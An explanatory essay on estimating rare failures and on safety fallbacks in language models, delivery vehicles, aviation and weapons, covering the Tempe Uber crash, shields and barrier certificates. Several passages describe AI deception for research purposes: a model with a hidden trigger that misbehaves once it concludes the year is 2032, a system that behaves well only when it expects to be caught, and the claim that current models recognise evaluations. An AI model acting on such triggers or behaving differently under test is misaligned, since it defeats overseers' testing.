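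The average error was still large, at 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a typical factor of at least 3,000. But the probabilities were so small that, in absolute terms, the average error was less than two percentage points.

A simpler method fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Its average error was 2.4 powers of ten, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. An unbiased method would underestimate about half the time, so the straight-line method tends to overestimate the risk.

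Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which researchers can calculate directly from the model's output probabilities. This measure leaves out answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether a key word appeared anywhere in the answers. In this test, the forecasts of worst-query risk were wrong by a factor of only about 1.5 on average.

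Many small risks can also add up. If queries have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that at least one produces the behaviour is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), where Π means the product over all queries. For 100,000 queries that each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, this chance is 63%. The researchers found that the total risk could be high even when every individual probability was low. Their forecasts of this risk from 1,000 queries had an average error of 1.3 powers of ten, or a factor of 20.

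The forecasts depend heavily on which ten queries happen to score highest, and the test set may be too small to show how the tail behaves. The researchers checked the method on query sets up to 1,000 times as large as the test set, which is still far fewer than the billions of queries a popular model receives. The method also assumes that the most dangerous queries are more extreme versions of those in the test set. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a query contains a phrase that occurs once in ten million queries. A test set of 1,000 would almost certainly not contain it, so the ten highest scores and the forecast would be the same as for a model without this flaw.

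### Estimating from a model's internals

Hidden triggers like this phrase are one reason to study a network's internal workings as well as its outputs. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025), a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, gives the example of a model that checks its input for signs of the current year, behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032, and then does something completely different. Testers could show the model newspaper articles with false dates, but a capable model might notice other inconsistencies and recognize the test.

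Cryptographic hash functions provide a more extreme case. A hash function turns any input into a string of digits, and it is easy to calculate but very hard to reverse. Suppose a program misbehaves only when the hash of its input starts with 40 binary zeros. Finding a failure by testing inputs one by one would take about a trillion tries. But someone who could read the program would see the condition and could estimate its probability as 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, without finding an input that meets it.

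Wu and Hilton (2024) tested whether such estimates are possible for small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. The models had one, two or four layers and received random tokens as input. The task was to estimate how often a chosen token, such as "tree", would be the model's top choice for the next token. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which the researchers established by running each model about a billion times. They limited each estimation method to the computing power needed for about 100,000 runs.

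Their best method based on internals ran the model on many inputs, split the numbers in its last hidden layer into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part, including those from different runs. Suppose the event occurs when the two parts add up to at least 8, and three runs give 4 + 1, 1 + 4 and 2 + 2. No run reaches 8, but the 4 from the first run and the 4 from the second add up to 8. This is the only one of the nine possible combinations that produces the event, so the estimate is 1/9. With 100,000 runs there are 10 billion combinations, and a sorting method makes it unnecessary to check them one by one. The estimate is wrong if the two parts are not independent, for instance if the first part is never 4 when the second is.

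This method did better than plain sampling, but importance sampling did better still. For importance sampling, the researchers used the model's gradients to find inputs that made the chosen token more likely, then corrected for having favoured those inputs. The result is limited evidence against using internals in general, because the first method used only the last hidden layer. Hilton hopes that future methods will make much more use of earlier layers.

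Researchers at the center have since turned to simpler networks, with random weights and no training. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that estimates such a network's average output without running the network on any input. The method starts with the distribution of possible inputs and calculates layer by layer how the network transforms it. At each layer, it tracks the average of each internal value, how the values vary together, and some of the ways they depart from a normal distribution.

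In one test, the new method estimated the probability that an output value exceeds a high threshold in networks with four hidden layers. With enough computing power for 5,695 samples, ordinary sampling is worse than guessing zero once that probability falls below one in 5,695. The new method had a relative error of less than 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, or about one in 570,000. It still outperformed the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than one in 5,695. In a separate test of average outputs, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers.

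Training creates structure in a network that this method does not track. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that handling trained networks is essential for practical use. Progress has been slow even on tiny trained networks. In the center's *AlgZoo*, researchers worked out by hand that a trained network with 10 parameters should make an error about once in 13,000 inputs, which was very close to the measured rate. But for a network with 432 parameters, trained to find the second-largest of ten numbers, they would consider even matching random sampling a "major research breakthrough".

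Large models are much harder to analyse. In *Returning to ARC*, the center's executive director writes that nobody can analyse how GPT-5.6 works and predict from that how often it will solve simple mathematics problems, although it is easy to find out by running the model. The director estimates about a 10% chance that the center will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

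The center also sought outside ideas by organizing a contest with AIcrowd, a competition platform. The contest offered $100,000 in prizes for better estimates on random networks. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* lists October 17, 2026, as the deadline for the final round, which used networks with 16 layers.

### When real use differs from the tests

All these methods estimate a failure rate for a particular mix of situations, which may differ from the mix in real use. Suppose wet, low-sun scenes rise from 0.1% of the delivery vehicle's driving in summer to 2% in winter. Its failure rate rises from one in 100,000 to one in 5,000, although its policy has not changed. If the engineers know the new mix, they can reuse their 1,000 importance-sampling tests by counting each of the 5 failures as 0.02/0.5, or 0.04. The new estimate is 5 × 0.04/1,000, or one in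 5,000. But reweighting cannot account for a kind of scene that the tests never included, such as the first snowfall.

Jones and colleagues assume that a language model's test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when the distributions differ. They hope past queries are representative for many kinds of risk, but acknowledge that people trying to misuse a model may adapt to its responses and that ordinary users may find new uses for it.

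The rewording experiment shows that even a small change can matter a lot. Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst-case risk on queries outside the test set, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the 7,725 rewordings at random, using 30% to make the predictions and 70% to check them, so nearly every request would have had rewordings in both groups. The result supports predictions about new wordings of familiar requests, but provides little evidence about new requests.

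Methods that use a model's internals also need a distribution of inputs. At Hilton's talk, an audience member asked why the probability of a catastrophe on ordinary inputs should be representative of the probability on harder ones. Hilton replied that testers would still have to think of plausible situations, but not find the exact input that sets off the failure. In the 2032 example, they could randomize the president's name and other details they cannot predict. Suppose three internal signals must all be active for the model to conclude that the year is 2032, and each is active on one in 1,000 of these randomized inputs. If the signals are independent, an estimation method could calculate a probability of one in a billion without finding an input that activates all three.

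Clean tests are also weak evidence about a system that behaves well only when it expects misbehavior to be caught. A million clean tests of such a system would put an upper bound on its failure rate only in situations that it classifies as tests. *Returning to ARC* argues that current AI systems already recognize when someone is evaluating them.

Measuring risk during real use avoids part of this problem. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among the queries a deployed model receives, and using it to forecast how much longer the model can run at low risk. Developers could update the forecast as queries change. This would give them time to act if the risk rises gradually, but not if a hidden trigger causes a failure the first time it appears.

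## How should a system decide when to take a rare emergency action?

Suppose the delivery vehicle's engineers add an emergency stop, which brakes much harder than an ordinary one, and a detector that triggers it. Even if the detector is rarely wrong, most emergency stops will be needless, because emergencies are rare. The engineers have to decide how many needless stops they will accept to avoid missing a needed one.

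### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an emergency arises once in 100,000 decisions, and a detector recognizes 99% of emergencies but raises a false alarm on one in 10,000 of the other decisions. In 100,000 decisions, it raises an average of 0.99 true alarms and about 10 false ones. If the system makes an emergency stop at every alarm, only about 9% of its stops (0.99/10.99) are needed.

Bayes' rule expresses this calculation in general form. If E stands for an emergency and A for an alarm, then

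P(E|A) = P(A|E)P(E) / [P(A|E)P(E) + P(A|not E)P(not E)]

Here P(E) is the base rate, or how often emergencies occur. With the numbers above, the rule gives 0.0000099/(0.0000099 + 0.0001), or 9%.

A detector that recognized every emergency would raise this share only slightly, to 9.1%. Reducing false alarms to one in a million decisions would raise it to 91%, but confirming that rate would take three million independent decisions without a false alarm.

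A simpler remedy is to wait for a second alarm before braking, but how much this helps depends on whether false alarms at successive decisions are independent. If they were, two in a row would occur only once in 100 million decisions, and 99.9% of emergency stops would be necessary. They probably aren't, because a reflection that looks like a child will probably still look like one a tenth of a second later. Waiting also uses up distance that the vehicle may need for braking.

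### Where to set the threshold

The best time to brake depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability of an emergency given the sensor readings, N the cost of a needless stop, and M the cost of missing an emergency. If a needed stop prevents all the harm, stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p)N and continuing has an expected cost of pM. Stopping is therefore better when

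p > N/(N + M)

If missing an emergency is 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the vehicle should stop whenever the probability of an emergency is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. An alarm that is right 9% of the time is far above this threshold, so the vehicle should stop at every alarm. If each needless stop counts as one unit of harm, then over 100,000 decisions the needless stops add up to 10 units and the missed emergencies to 0.01 × 1,000, or 10 more. Without the detector, the total would be 1,000 units.

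A vehicle that takes the more likely of two actions, continuing or stopping, stops only when the probability of "stop" is above 50%. That threshold is right only if stopping needlessly and failing to stop are equally bad. When a van half hides the child, the policy gives "stop" a probability of 45%, so the vehicle keeps driving. A threshold of 0.1% would make it stop, but the policy also gives "stop" a probability of 0.06% when the pavement is empty, and a small error in that estimate could make the vehicle stop constantly. The policy's probabilities also reflect how often operators stopped, which is not quite the same as how often there was an emergency.

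Braking may also come too late to prevent all the harm. If it prevents a fraction e of the harm, the threshold becomes N/(N + eM). With e = 0.2, the threshold rises from 0.1% to only 0.5%, so late braking can be worthwhile even when an emergency is unlikely.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was travelling at 44 miles per hour when its radar first detected her. Its software then changed its classification of her repeatedly:

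| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
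| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore treated a person who had been crossing for several seconds as a series of new objects. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. At 1.5 seconds before impact it planned to steer around her, but at 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible.

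The software now recognized an emergency, but it delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. After that second, the software could brake hard only if doing so would prevent the collision entirely. It was too late for that, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour. In terms of the threshold formula, Uber's rule treated e as zero whenever e was less than one.

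The one-second delay was probably a less serious flaw than the software's late recognition of the emergency. The software had already lost 4.4 seconds to wrong classifications and predictions, and the recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian by the time it recognized the emergency. The software also let braking increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. By a rough calculation, braking immediately within this limit would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 miles per hour. With the limit of 20 that Uber later adopted, the impact speed would have been about 23 miles per hour. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked in time to avoid her.

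The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, its emergency braking avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. These simulations assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had designed the pedestrian function for speeds up to 43 miles per hour, about the car's speed. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing centre, recreated the crash on a track with a moving dummy, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

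With Volvo's system off, the car depended on its operator in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause of the crash, with Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

Uber later removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking even when it could only make a crash less severe, and kept Volvo's system on. It reported no increase in false emergency braking. But it had also improved the software and reduced its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour, so the report does not show that the delay was unnecessary at the higher speed.

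### What needless braking costs

Uber had reason to worry about false alarms, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. In May 2026, Hyundai decided to recall 421,078 vehicles over this risk. Hyundai told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026) that the front camera software was "conservatively tuned" and could brake earlier than drivers expected. The company had received 376 reports, including four of rear-end crashes that allegedly injured four people.

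Hyundai's remedy is new software that in effect moves the threshold by changing when the brakes activate and how close the vehicle ahead must be. This should reduce needless braking but might also delay some needed braking. Hyundai's report gives the number of crashes linked to early braking but not the number that early braking prevented, so it does not show which threshold is safer overall.

NHTSA also opened an investigation of Freightliner and Western Star heavy trucks on October 23, 2025 (*Automatic Emergency Braking Errors*, 2025). In April 2026, it told the manufacturer, Daimler, that it had 32 reports of trucks braking with no collision imminent (*Information Request ID EA25006-01*, 2026). It asked for the system's thresholds, any required false-alarm rate, and its receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of emergencies detected against the share of false alarms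 as the threshold changes. The curve shows how many more emergencies the system would miss if Daimler made it less sensitive.

The harm from needless braking depends partly on how hard the vehicle brakes. In June 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation of 695,000 Teslas that could slow unexpectedly while using cruise control or driver assistance. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (NHTSA, 2026) counts about 25,900 incidents and no collisions. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 miles per hour over one to three seconds, and drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator. The agency cited a "low demonstrated hazard" but noted that closing the case did not rule out a defect. The investigation did not cover the cars' separate emergency braking.

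The traffic behind the vehicle matters too. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) lists four crashes and three injuries involving sudden braking by automated vehicles made by Zoox, a robotaxi company. In its recall notice, NHTSA (2025) lists a motorcyclist rapidly approaching from behind as one possible trigger for the braking. A needless stop is especially dangerous in that situation.

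A system should therefore adjust its threshold to the situation. If a cyclist close behind the delivery vehicle made a needless stop 200 times as harmful, the threshold would rise from 0.1% to 17%. An alarm that was right only 9% of the time would no longer justify an emergency stop.

### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers can also avoid relying entirely on a learned system's judgement. In the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller does the normal work and a simple one stands by. The simple controller may be slow or inefficient, but engineers can check it thoroughly. The design works as follows:

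1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. A decision module checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe after that action.
3. If it could, the system carries out the action. If not, the simple controller takes over.
4. The complex controller regains control once the system is well within safe limits.

Suppose the delivery vehicle's simple controller only brakes, slowing the vehicle by 2 metres per second every second. Stopping from speed v at deceleration a takes a distance of v²/(2a), so at 2 metres per second the vehicle needs 1 metre to stop. It also travels 0.2 metres between decisions. If a wall is 1.3 metres away, the module allows "continue", because the vehicle will still have 1.1 metres left at the next decision. At 1.1 metres, continuing would leave only 0.9 metres, less than it needs to stop, so the simple controller brakes.

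This check doesn't require an estimate of how likely the learned policy is to make a mistake. Even a policy that always continues could not drive the vehicle into the wall, as long as the distance reading, the brakes and the decision module all work.

### Shields

A shield applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning by blocking dangerous actions one at a time. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues described a general version in 2018. Engineers first define the states that the system must never enter, such as being in the road. They build a simplified model of how each action changes the situation, including the worst that other people and vehicles might do. A program uses this model to calculate the safe states, from which the system can always avoid the forbidden ones. At each decision, the shield blocks any action that could take the system out of these safe states.

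Suppose a child runs in front of the delivery vehicle, with a busy road on the vehicle's left. A poorly trained policy gives "continue" a probability of 99.3%, "stop" 0.5%, and each swerve 0.1%. The shield blocks "continue" and "swerve left". After rescaling, "stop" has a probability of 83% and "swerve right" has 17%. Both remaining actions are safe if the model is correct.

The shield removes actions because they are dangerous, whereas a min-p cutoff removes those the policy considers unlikely and would keep only "continue" here. A shield can therefore prevent both missed emergency actions and unwarranted ones, but it cannot ensure that the vehicle swerves well.

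A shield can also protect a system while it learns by trial and error. But a policy that has always trained behind a shield may never have learned to avoid the blocked actions itself, so removing the shield later could be dangerous.

The main difficulty is obtaining a model of how the environment responds to actions. Prashant and Easwaran (2026) note in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* that many methods for proving a learned policy safe need to know or learn this model, which becomes impractical in complex environments.

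### Barrier certificates

Another way to mark out safe behaviour is a barrier certificate, a function B that assigns a number to every state of the system. It has three properties:

- B is zero or more in every starting state.
- B is negative in every unsafe state.
- B never becomes negative as the system moves from a state where it is zero or more.

A system that meets these conditions can never reach an unsafe state, because B would have to become negative on the way.

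For the delivery vehicle approaching a wall, let d be the distance to the wall. A suitable function is

B = d − v²/2a

This is the distance left over if the vehicle starts braking now. In a very short time t of braking, d shrinks by vt. The speed falls by at, so v²/2a also shrinks by vt, and B stays the same. So if the vehicle starts braking while B is zero or more, it will stop before the wall or exactly at it.

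The proof depends on an accurate value of a. If wet leaves halve the braking force, the stopping distance doubles and B falls as the vehicle brakes. A vehicle moving at 2 metres per second that starts braking on the leaves 1 metre from the wall will hit it at 1.4 metres per second.

### A probabilistic certificate

A probabilistic version from June 2026 replaces the model of the environment with sampled runs. Prashant and Easwaran tested it on two standard simulations, a four-legged robot called Ant and a cart that balances a pole. They trained a policy in the ordinary way, along with a second network that compressed each camera image into a short list of numbers. Then they ran the policy 1,000 times and recorded which runs broke the safety rules.

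From these runs, their program fitted two barrier functions to the compressed images, one strict and one permissive. States that satisfy only the permissive function are "tentatively unsafe". The researchers continued training from situations likely to lead to such states, then calculated new lower and upper bounds on the probability that a run breaks the rules:

| Simulation | After ordinary training | After more ordinary training | After training on tentatively unsafe states |
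|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 11% to 41% | 20% to 45% | 9% to 18% |
| Cart and pole | 21% to 48% | 21% to 43% | 10% to 15% |

The new training narrowed the bounds much more than additional ordinary training did, but even the best upper bound, 15%, would be far too high for a vehicle. The number of runs also limits what the method can guarantee. At the 99.9% confidence level the researchers aimed for, even 1,000 runs without a violation would show only that the violation rate was below about 0.7%.

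The guarantee assumes that the starting states are safe and that the sampled runs are representative of real use. The second assumption may be harder to meet in practice. Prashant and Easwaran call it "trivial", but in their introduction they list differences between training and deployment among the obstacles to safety. A certificate based on the delivery vehicle's summer driving would not cover winter driving. The engineers would also need a new certificate whenever they retrained the policy.

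### When the sensors are wrong

Simplex, shields and barrier certificates all depend on an accurate description of the situation. In Tempe, even a proven braking rule would not have helped if its only input had described a stationary object in the next lane.

Gadd's *Understanding and controlling deviations from required behaviour* describes several sources of such errors. Lens flare and material stuck to the lens affect cameras, multiple reflections affect radar, and parked vehicles can hide the kerb from laser sensors. A hidden kerb could make the delivery vehicle's shield miscalculate where the pavement ends and allow a swerve into the road.

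Gadd recommends that vehicles detect when their sensor readings differ markedly from their training data. A vehicle could then slow down before it makes a mistake. But unfamiliar scenes are often harmless, so this detector would also raise false alarms.

Separate sensors offer some protection. Volvo's emergency braking used its own radar and camera and did not depend on Uber's classifications. But fog or darkness can affect several sensors at once, so their errors are not fully independent.

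### The safety layer's own false alarms

A safety layer has to decide when to intervene, so it faces the same base-rate problem as the detector. A more cautious layer misses fewer emergencies but makes more unnecessary interventions.

Suppose the Simplex module assumes that any child might run towards the delivery vehicle at 3 metres per second. The vehicle takes one second to stop after its next decision, so the child could cover 3.3 metres by the time it stops. Adding the vehicle's own 1.2 metres, the module would have to brake for every child standing within 4.5 metres, though hardly any would run. If the module instead assumed that children stand still, it would brake less often but would not guarantee safety when one ran.

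Adding a second detector involves a similar choice. Suppose it is as accurate as the first and makes independent errors. The vehicle could brake when either detector raises an alarm, or only when both do. The table shows results for 100,000 decisions, which include one emergency on average. The last two columns give the total harm from mistakes, with one needless stop counted as one unit.

| Rule | Emergencies missed | Needless stops | Share of stops needed | Cost if a miss costs 1,000 | Cost if a miss costs 10,000 |
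|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1% | 10 | 9% | 20 | 110 |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 20 | 5% | 20 | 21 |
| Both of two | 2% | 0.001 | 99.9% | 20 | 199 |

If the system brakes only when both alarms go off, almost every stop is needed. But if a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, this rule is the worst of the three, and braking when either alarm goes off is the best. The share of stops that are needed is therefore a poor measure of a safety layer unless we also consider how bad each kind of error is.

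### Testing the fallback

If a safety layer rarely intervenes, its fallback rarely runs, and any faults in the fallback may go unnoticed until an emergency. In Tempe, the main fallback was a person. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing an automated system's failures when those failures are rare. Automated fallbacks can fail too. After a Cruise car hit a pedestrian, its automated fallback was to pull over, which made the harm worse.

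Ordinary driving tests can also make it hard to distinguish a policy's behavior from its fallback's. In *Explainable AI analysis of brake control in CARLA*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2026) trained a braking policy to imitate a hand-designed one in a driving simulator and added a rule-based fallback for risky situations. In one simulated town, the combined system seemed to weigh hazards much as the hand-designed policy did, but largely because of the fallback. Results from another town showed the learned policy's own behavior more clearly. Engineers therefore need to test the policy and the fallback separately as well as together.

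Engineers can test a simple fallback far more often than the system uses it, which is the best reply to the worry about unpractised fallbacks. By the rule of three, they need 3,000 emergency stops without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 fail. If the delivery vehicle has one emergency in 100,000 decisions, 3,000 emergencies would take about 8,300 hours of driving. On a test track, at one stop per minute, they would take 50 hours. Five speeds, four slopes, five surfaces and three loads give 300 combinations, so the engineers could try each one ten times. This method could not cover the situations that a learned driving policy might face.

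Volvo's emergency braking shows how such tests can work. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, tested a Volvo S90 that had the same generation of technology as Uber's XC90 in Tempe. According to NTSB, the S90 avoided hitting an adult crossing its path at speeds up to 37 miles per hour. Testers could repeat that emergency on demand, whereas Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before a fatal crash exposed the flaw in its software.

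Industrial plants test fallbacks regularly for the same reason. A shutdown valve may stay open for months and get stuck without anyone noticing. If such faults develop at a constant low rate λ and engineers test the valve at intervals of T, a fault goes unnoticed for T/2 on average, so the chance that the valve fails when needed is about λT/2. For a fault that develops once in 50 years on average, this is 1% with yearly tests and 0.08% with monthly ones. Some plants also close the valve only partway, to check that it can move while production continues.

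These tests show whether the fallback works once triggered, but not whether the system triggers it at the right time or whether it suits the situation. For example, a delivery vehicle might stop as designed but be on a railway crossing, where a train could hit it. The engineers could change the decision module so that the vehicle enters the crossing only if it has room to stop on the far side, and keeps moving until it is off the tracks. But these rules make the fallback more complex, and each one needs its own tests.

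## How predictable must an autonomous system be?

Engineers can rehearse the delivery vehicle's emergency stop thousands of times, but they can't rehearse every situation that its learned policy will meet. The acceptable level of remaining uncertainty depends on the field. Aviation regulators set a numerical limit on catastrophic failures, while carmakers have to argue that the remaining risk is reasonable. The Red Cross wants to ban any autonomous weapon whose effects its users can't predict well enough, whatever its failure rate.

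### One in a billion flight hours

US rules require any failure that could destroy a large passenger aircraft to be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B (2024) interprets this as about once per billion flight hours or less. Regulators derived this number from old accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them, which gives one per billion hours for each. The rules also forbid designs in which a single failure can be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

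By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate of at most one failure per billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need 342 years to log that many hours.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA applied this reasoning to software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also rejected two ways to reduce the testing required. Extrapolating from how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs would still take an impractical amount of testing to reach such low rates. Having separate teams write three versions of a program, and letting the versions vote, relies on the versions failing independently. If they did, and each failed once in 100,000 hours, two would fail in the same hour about three times in ten billion hours. But experiments had shown that separately written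 programs tend to fail on the same inputs, and showing that a particular set of versions fails independently would take as much testing as showing that the system meets the original target.

Aviation regulators check how developers wrote their software rather than asking them to prove its failure rate. DO-178C, the main industry standard, requires the most thorough checks for the most critical programs, and developers must trace the code back to written requirements. Such tracing is difficult for a learned policy. An inspector can ask which requirement a line of braking code fulfils, but no single number in a delivery vehicle's network corresponds to "swerve when a car door opens".

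### Arguing that a vehicle is safe enough

ISO 21448 (2022), an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, a car may swerve at a reflection in a puddle because its design is inadequate, even though every part is working as designed. The standard divides situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. They choose their own numerical criteria and have to justify them.

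Koopman helped write UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The standard does not set a pass mark or prescribe particular tests. After release, developers must monitor the assumptions behind the argument. For example, the engineers might assume in the delivery vehicle's safety case that children run in front of the vehicle at most once in 100,000 decisions. If the fleet's records showed twice that rate, they would have to revise the argument even if no vehicle had hit anyone.

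*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the assurance company DNV, recommends replacing "we found no failures in this sample" with an upper bound on the failure rate under stated assumptions. The bound is only as good as the simulator and the assumed mix of situations, but others can examine and challenge those assumptions.

The United Nations has moved towards making this approach law. On June 24, 2026, its vehicle-standards forum adopted a regulation for fully automated driving, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation is based on a safety case and a safety management system. Manufacturers must show that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, and they must keep monitoring it once it is on the road.

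UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) predicted that the rules would take effect in about a month, but they were still not in force in early December. The United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object in its treaty notice of July 30, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. The United States is not a party to the agreement behind the regulation.

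The comparison with a competent human leaves room for dispute, because a vehicle might crash far less often than people do and still make a mistake that no competent driver would make. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from FIA, the international federation of motoring organizations, calls the rules a beginning, not a "definitive validation of this technology".

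### Weapons with unpredictable effects

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from fighters, and to judge beforehand whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The committee argued that a commander cannot make that judgement without knowing roughly what the weapon will do, whatever its failure rate.

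The Red Cross also called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for limits on what other autonomous weapons may attack and on where and for how long they may operate. Such limits make a weapon more predictable without changing its software. A weapon that can attack only warships, for one hour, in an empty stretch of sea will encounter far fewer unfamiliar situations than one that patrols a city for a month.

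Some military powers have resisted new rules or proposed narrower ones:

- The United States has argued that existing law is sufficient and that autonomous functions can reduce civilian casualties by making attacks more accurate. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires tests showing that such weapons work as anticipated in realistic conditions.
- Russia has also argued that existing law is sufficient.
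- China has described unacceptable weapons as having five features, including that nobody can stop them once launched and that they can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon needs all five, an unpredictable one with an off switch would not count.

The latest talks on autonomous weapons took place in Geneva from November 16 to 21, 2026, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Midway through, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favor of a binding agreement. But all 128 parties to the convention must agree, and the conference ended with a much weaker mandate to draft a text that may not be legally binding. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays *The Guardian*'s reporting, attributes the collapse to Russian objections, while JURIST's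 *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes it to both Russia and the United States.

The American argument about accuracy and the Red Cross's argument about foresight can both be right. A weapon might harm fewer civilians on average even if its commander cannot predict which attacks will go wrong. The same disagreement arises over driverless cars, where there is much more evidence.

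### The case for averages

If driverless cars injure fewer people than human drivers, delaying them until they stop making strange mistakes will lead to more injuries. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND made this argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). In nearly all the scenarios they modelled, allowing cars that were 10% safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting for nearly perfect ones.

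The best current evidence comes from Waymo, which publishes its crash figures and compares them with estimates for human drivers covering the same distance in the same parts of the same cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver:

| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
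| Any injury | 82% | 841 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 87 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% | 56 |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% | 36 |

The first row implies about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, even though three is a small number. With three observed crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number is about 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 would be 85% below the human figure.

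A common objection, which Koopman makes in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), is that a lower average risk is not enough if a vehicle shifts risk onto pedestrians and other vulnerable people. In the last three rows, the risk to all three vulnerable groups fell.

The comparison has limits. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries. Deaths alone are too rare for a useful comparison, since at the national rate human drivers would have had only about three fatal crashes over this distance. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The human estimates also exclude freeways.

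The averages also combine very different kinds of crashes. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than expected (15 instead of 404), but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes (88 instead of 169). Rear-end crashes therefore make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. The figures count crashes regardless of fault, so they don't show how often the Waymo was the car in front or whether it had braked needlessly.

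### The case for judging strange failures separately

In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars because their software could fail to recognize construction zones and closed ramps on freeways. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, every recalled car had the fault. Cars had driven into closed zones in San Francisco and Phoenix.

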